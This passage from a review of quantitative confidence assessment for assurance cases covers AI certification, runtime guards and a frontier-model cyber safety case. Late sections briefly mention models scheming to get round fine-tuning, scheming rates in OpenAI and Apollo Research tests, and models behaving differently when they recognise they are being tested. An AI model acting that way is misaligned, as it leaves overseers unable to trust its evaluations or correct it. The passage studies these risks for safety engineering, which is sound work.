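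They insist that people build each network by hand, because an assurance argument does not contain the dependencies that a network needs. They therefore object to techniques that generate a network automatically from the argument or reuse a standard pattern, as Zhao and colleagues did. For most steps they prefer the simple rules, or a theory developed for a particular combination of evidence.

They reject Dempster–Shafer theory and related theories for this purpose. They write that such theories might suit weighing evidence but poorly represent the logical reasoning that makes up the interior of an assurance argument. They also cite doubts about Dempster's rule for combining evidence and note that it has many rivals. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers deal with disbelief by resolving defeaters, so none should remain to include in a calculation.

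The remaining issue is uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, a related theory that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. With the paper's usual settings, an assessor with no evidence has uncertainty of 1, while one with 49 observations for a claim and 49 against has uncertainty of 0.02. Both have an expected probability of 0.5, so a single probability doesn't show the difference. Resolving defeaters doesn't show it either, since a claim can have little evidence and no known objection.

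### One weak subclaim among many

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their new rules, like most others, respond weakly to one low value among many. Their rule for partitions uses the same arithmetic as Yamamoto's weighted average and resembles the averaging that Ayoub and colleagues used. Both of those earlier methods failed in the NASA study. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore still rely on reviewers to reject the worthless proof, and to treat a bad operating record as a defeater and resolve it, before anyone calculates confidence.

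This is a good answer for a subclaim that is almost certainly false, but it is less convincing for one that reviewers accept with some hesitation. Suppose they judge that twenty hazards have been eliminated, with 99% confidence in nineteen of them and 70% in the last. The average is 97.6%, and the method has no rule against counting a subclaim as true at 70% confidence.

If the parent claim is that all twenty hazards have been eliminated, its probability cannot exceed 70%, because it is false if any subclaim is false. The average makes sense only if the 70% means that the evidence has removed 70% of the concerns about that hazard, and the total means the share of all concerns removed. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that the claim is true, which is a different quantity, though the share of concerns removed may also be useful. An assessor who is asked for confidence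 that a hazard has been eliminated could easily give the share of concerns removed instead.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numerical assessment to reveal weakly supported subclaims that a true-or-false judgement would miss. If the figure for one hazard falls from 99% to 70%, an assessor who looks at the individual figures will notice, but the average moves only from 0.99 to 0.976. They also suggest keeping the old rules as warning signs, which works here because the confidence given by the sum-of-doubts rule drops from 0.80 to 0.51.

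Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism of Cyra and Górski's multiplication and say they gave up the product as a general rule because of results like those criticized. Under the new method, twenty equally weighted hazards at 95% each give 95%, where multiplication gave 36%.

### Splitting a hazard into ten

Graydon and Holloway had also shown that confidence could change when an analyst merely listed the hazards differently. Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If an analyst replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, all at 95%, the average becomes 90.9%.

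They call the example "contrived". They say that arguments usually divide naturally, and that when developers can choose how to divide one, confidence in the subclaims will change to compensate. For example, if developers divide a test campaign into ten parts, each part deserves less confidence than the whole.

The test campaign is a poor comparison because dividing it leaves less evidence for each claim and so lowers confidence, whereas dividing a hazard makes each claim narrower and so raises it. If an assessor is 95% confident that the developers have controlled all ten parts of a hazard, confidence in any one part must be at least 95%, since controlling all ten includes controlling that one. The average after the split is then at least 90.9%, so confidence in the subclaims does not compensate.

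Bloomfield and Rushby's own weighted rule contains a better reply. If the first hazard carries half the risk, its ten parts should share that half, at 5% each. The calculation is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 72.5% again, so splitting the hazard doesn't change the result as long as its total risk weight stays fixed.

Someone still has to justify the weights, and Graydon and Holloway had already found that earlier techniques lacked such a justification. A hazard analysis that estimates likelihood and severity could supply weights for hazards. It is harder to see how to divide the concerns between the specification and the test oracle, and Bloomfield and Rushby simply average the two.

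### Doubting the hazard list again

In Zhao and colleagues' network, confidence in safety barely changed when confidence in the hazard list fell sharply. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply confidence in the list by the 90% confidence that hazards A and B have been eliminated. This gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. For the pessimistic case, they write that confidence in the list is 0.01%, which would give 0.009%. The NASA memorandum has 0.1%, in both its main text and its appendix on the technique, so the result should be 0.09%. The error doesn't affect their reply, because reviewers would reject the sideclaim as false at either value.

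Multiplication makes the hazard list matter, but it also assumes that the parent claim must be false if the sideclaim is. An incomplete hazard list does not make a system unsafe, because the missing hazard might be trivial or some other control might deal with it. Bloomfield and Rushby make the most pessimistic assumption possible, which is safer than Zhao and colleagues' optimistic one but can give odd results.

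One of these is in their own example of testing and static analysis. They combine 95% confidence in the testing with 90% in the static analysis to get 99.5%. They then suppose 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, which reduces the result to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the developer appears to lose confidence by doing more work, though they take it to mean that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

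If the methods turn out not to be independent, the test results are still there. In the worst case, the static analysis repeats what testing already showed and confidence stays at 95%. Allowing for this gives

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

The general form is P(C) = P(C|W) × P(W) + P(C|¬W) × P(¬W), where C is the parent claim and W the sideclaim. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim keeps only the first term.

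Others had noticed the missing term. Herd and colleagues require an assessor to state separately how credible a claim is if its assumption fails. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, argue that a false sideclaim should leave the parent claim uncertain, not false. They note that a probability of 0.5 could represent this uncertainty, which would give 94.55% in the example, still slightly less than testing alone. But they warn against using it because it suggests more precision than the assessor's knowledge supports. They prefer to label each claim true, false or uncertain.

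Bloomfield and Rushby use the two-term form themselves at the end of their report, for overall risk. They add the risk if the assurance argument is correct to the risk if it isn't, each weighted by the probability of that case. An assessor could do the same at each step, but would need another estimate for every sideclaim.

### What remains untested

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the method avoids known bad results, but their report contains no experiment on repeatability or prediction, which Graydon and Holloway had asked for. The choice of rule makes repeatability harder to achieve. Two assessors might agree on confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three subclaims but disagree on how the subclaims are related. An assessor who regards them as diverse is left with a doubt of 0.003, while one who regards them as equal partitions is left with 0.15. Assessors can also adjust any step by a factor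 they choose.

No one appears to have published an independent trial of the method by December 2026. In the closest work on practicality, *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort of applying three other methods to an argument of about 350 nodes. Their model gave 13 hours for their own method, Certus, 14 for a Bayesian network and 26 for a Dempster–Shafer method. It assumes five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for each decision about a reasoning step, so evidence takes up about 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Choosing a rule for each step might therefore add little time to Bloomfield and Rushby's method, but justifying weights and independence could take far longer than half a minute.

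The two sides are closer on how to use the result than their argument over counterexamples suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals at low temperatures. They also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which decision-makers interpreted the words "fair chance" differently. They want a number to supplement reviewers' judgement and to compare options. They don't propose using it to decide whether a critical system goes into service, the use Graydon and Holloway objected to.

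## Numerical confidence and the certification of AI, 2024 to 2026

Catastrophic failures of commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of an entire aircraft type. Modern types make between 100 million and a billion flights, so the critical failure rate can be at most about one per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why testing alone cannot demonstrate such a rate. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. A billion hours of testing would take more than 100,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

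The even odds come from treating all failure rates as equally likely before the test. On that assumption the chance of m further hours without failure is n/(n + m), so the chance of another 10n hours is only 1 in 11.

An assessor with good reason to believe that the system has no critical faults can predict a much longer period without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the probability that the system has no such faults and makes the most pessimistic assumption about how a faulty system would behave. They conclude that if this probability is 95%, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely.

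Working through the calculation shows how much depends on the initial 95%. Let x be the average number of failures that a faulty system would have in n hours. The chance of another 10n hours without failure is

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−11x)) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−x)).

The lowest value of this is about 96%, when x is about 0.24. But the assessor could have predicted at least 95% before running any tests, because a system with no critical faults has no critical failures. If the assessor starts from 50% instead, the lowest value is about 60%. In the worst case the tests add little, and most of the confidence has to come from the assurance case.

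A manufacturer can build up the evidence in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the few aircraft in service in the first year will fly a total of 100,000 hours. Given the 95% belief, 10,000 hours of testing would support a prediction for that year, and the year's service would then support one for the larger fleet in the next. Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, criticises this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is a justified prior belief. Even then, the approach exposes early users to more risk and assumes that the future will resemble the past, an assumption the developer would have to justify again after each software update.

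### Trusting the system around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a belief that a component has no critical faults must rest on understanding how it works and why it has the properties it needs. In the June 2025 revision of their report, they call this understanding "currently infeasible" for AI and machine learning. Such a component learns its behaviour from examples, and its workings are too opaque to explain why it will behave safely in other cases.

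Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to trust the AI as little as possible. Other components, called guards, check its behaviour while it runs, and several layers of protection limit the harm if one fails. Ideally a guard is conventional software simple enough to verify. In a self-driving car, however, a guard that has to recognise other vehicles probably needs AI too. In that case they want the guard to work differently from the main system and to have simpler guards behind it. They contrast this approach with making the AI itself trustworthy through training and built-in restrictions, but accept that practical systems will combine the two.

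In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque AI systems "an intractable problem" and urge regulators to assess the deployed application instead of the model alone. The US aviation regulator already works this way. It certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they found no mention of guards or layered protection in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on weaker methods, such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

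The same paper gives a reason to worry about more than the AI component. Bloomfield and Rushby trace software-related accidents in modern aircraft to flawed safety requirements, and none to software that failed to meet its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An AI system with excellent guards could fail in the same way if its developers missed a hazard.

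Guards suit systems with a definite job, where engineers can specify which behaviour is dangerous. Guards are harder to design for a general-purpose model that writes software or does research. Its output may be harmful because the model is good at the task, for example if it helps an attacker find a weakness in a computer network.

### A trial on a frontier model

The trial in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which Steve Barrett and five colleagues published in February 2025, dealt with this kind of misuse. They started from a template by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere for arguing that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Developers can test whether a model helps with known kinds of attack, but not with attacks nobody has thought of, so the template relies on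 monitoring after release.

Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for withdrawing the model. A sideclaim is that the steps follow each other without delay. To link the deadline to harm, they argued that no new type of attack has yet caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection, so one that uses AI will not either.

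They chose the following probabilities for illustration.

| Part of the argument | Claim, given its evidence | Sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Withdrawal within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between steps | n/a | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of 0. The product rule gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues also round to 0.2. An assessor with equal confidence in all seven items would need about 99.3% in each to reach 95% overall under either rule. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and the fragment is only a small part of the full case. With 100 items, the product rule would require 99.95% in each. Even 95% might be far too low for a system that could do great harm, and Assurance 2.0 sets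 no threshold.

Strictly, this argument should not have received a number. Barrett and colleagues had attached two unresolved defeaters to it: that attacks sometimes go unnoticed for weeks, and that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Under Assurance 2.0, these leave the top claim unsupported. Barrett and colleagues knew this but carried on to learn how the method works.

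They could still use the defeaters to try the comparative approach that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They supposed that refuting the first would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the second would raise the result only to 0.20. They combined these gains with estimates of how likely each defeater was to be right and how much work it would take to investigate, and concluded that the developer should start with the first.

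### Asking language models for the probabilities

Many of the inputs are forecasts, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable model within a day. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to consult human experts, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the spread of estimates fell below ten percentage points.

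They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, because a forecaster who always gives the average rate can also be well calibrated. The panel did avoid extreme probabilities more than the humans did.

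They then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the original template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73% of being right. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round fine-tuning, the further training developers use to bring out its abilities. Over ten runs the results varied by only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues counted as an advantage over human judgement. But Graydon and Holloway had warned that a repeatable method can still be wrong, and 50 copies of one model may share the same errors. The panel did not supply the probabilities for the seven-day calculation.

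Barrett and colleagues also objected to the manual adjustments that Assurance 2.0 allows, calling them ad hoc and subjective. They warned that such adjustments make assessments harder to reproduce or compare, and wanted limits on them, or at least a written justification for each. The December 2025 method still permits manual adjustments.

Another difficulty is assessing the risk that remains when developers cannot fully resolve a doubt about monitoring. Assurance 2.0 requires them to do this before accepting the risk. But the monitoring exists because nobody can foresee the attacks, so nobody can say how likely or harmful a missed one would be. Barrett and colleagues suggested relying more on an argument that society could withstand and recover from such an attack.

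They concluded that the process would produce better safety cases because it makes developers look systematically for gaps and doubts, even though the resulting numbers are hard to defend. They thought a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators was a more realistic aim than a trusted number. The trial supports the first conclusion only by example, since they did not compare cases written with and without the method.

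### Whether the low result was the formula's fault

Barrett and colleagues suspected that the assumption of independent claims had contributed to the low result. Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example in December 2025 and disagreed. They applied their rule for steps that depend on each other, reading the three estimates as already conditional. The right calculation is then the product:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 21.8%.

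They called this exact. They left out the overall sideclaim, which their own method would include and which brings the figure back to 17%.

The 21.8% figure is exact for the claim that all three steps meet their separate deadlines, but the parent claim is only that the whole process takes no more than seven days. If detection takes two days and revision takes four, the developer still has a day to withdraw the model. Barrett and colleagues had noticed that a quick revision could leave more time for withdrawal. The calculation also treats each step as a failure whenever its sideclaim is false. The true probability could therefore be higher than 21.8%, though probably not high enough to be reassuring, since the example gives the developer less than an even chance of detecting an attack on the first day. Better evidence might raise that chance, but a better formula would not. The inputs were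 invented, so the result gives no information about how quickly any real developer would respond.

### Using the number in a decision

The December 2025 report also describes how confidence in an argument could enter an estimate of risk:

R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_not-ok.

P is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is correct, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is not.

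Suppose a developer argues that a system will cause one serious accident in 10,000 years, and an assessor is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the assessor expects 100 accidents over the same period. The risk is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 accidents in 10,000 years.

The 5% chance that the argument is wrong accounts for 84% of this. The table compares some ways of changing the result.

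| Invented case | P | R_ok | R_not-ok | Accidents in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 1 | 100 | 5.95 |
| Safer design, if the argument is correct | 0.95 | 0.5 | 100 | 5.48 |
| Stronger argument | 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 1.99 |
| Added protection, if the argument is wrong | 0.95 | 1 | 10 | 1.45 |
| Confidence as low as in the trial | 0.17 | 1 | 100 | 83.17 |

Halving the developer's claimed risk makes little difference. Adding a guard that limits the harm when the argument is wrong helps more than raising confidence to 99%, which is a good reason to emphasize the surrounding system, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. At the level of confidence in the trial, the argument hardly reduces the risk.

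The formula gives a reliable result only if the estimate of R_not-ok is reliable. Engineers can often estimate what would happen if an aircraft component failed, because they know what else would prevent an accident. For a frontier model that turns out to have an unexpected ability, R_not-ok may be the hardest of the three numbers to estimate.

### What practitioners use

People who write and review assurance cases mostly work without such calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 of them, from several industries, for their 2025 journal article. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. One interviewee described introducing defeaters at a company that already wrote safety cases for each product release. Doing so revealed about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, around a dozen of which were hard to fix.

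Only two of the 19 interviewees had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one positively; the rest had no opinion or gave unclear answers. The main complaint was that nobody knows whether the methods work. Some interviewees added that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who are used to reliable figures elsewhere in engineering may trust it. Others doubted that experts could turn what they know about a piece of evidence into a probability. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%.

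The interviewee with the positive opinion had used Bayesian methods and found that experts gave useful answers when they started with an arbitrary figure and revised it based on evidence. That may make the task easier, but the starting figure could also influence the answer.

More than half of the interviewees mentioned the difficulty of knowing whether a given figure is high enough to deploy a system, which Graydon and Holloway had also raised. Only six had used any kind of confidence assessment to support a deployment decision, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system.

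Bloomfield and Rushby replied that they hope to allay these doubts by using numbers only alongside review, logic and defeaters, and by keeping the calculations simple. This partly answers the worry that a number will replace judgement, and simpler formulas should be easier to explain to a regulator. It does not answer the main complaint, which Graydon and Holloway also made: there is still no evidence that systems with higher scores are safer. The interviews are limited too, because Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional contacts and conducted the interviews before the new method existed. Most of the critics had never seriously used a quantitative method, so their opinions are better evidence of why engineers avoid such methods than of how well the methods work.

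### Certification practice for AI

Established industries often follow a standard instead of calculating confidence for each case. A manufacturer shows that it has done the work DO-178C or the car industry's ISO 26262 requires at a given level of risk, and that level is used in place of a judgement about how much assurance is enough. Barrett and colleagues noted that frontier AI had no comparable standard. In February 2025 they also knew of no standard guidelines on how frontier AI developers should assess confidence, and recommended that someone write them.

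In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, but that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive safety requirements. They find that the vast majority of safety-case analyses for frontier AI are qualitative. They accept this as a legitimate approach and expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for systems that are so uncertain and do not always respond the same way.

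The numbers in this work usually measure something narrower than confidence in a case. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could use that result as evidence, but an assessor would still have to judge whether the tests represented real use and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

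A more basic objection from Feakins and colleagues is that developers write many AI safety cases after building the model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it gives no reasoning to connect the evidence to the claim of no risk from new kinds of cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues had added some of that reasoning in their expanded version.

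Feakins and colleagues suggest developing industry standards around the capability levels at which AI companies already promise stronger safeguards. They compare these to safety integrity levels, which set how much a safety function must reduce risk, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about the latter. A standard of this kind could spare assessors from calculating confidence separately for every model. Whoever writes it would have to show that developers who follow it achieve the intended reduction in risk, and frontier AI has no long service record like aviation's to use as evidence.
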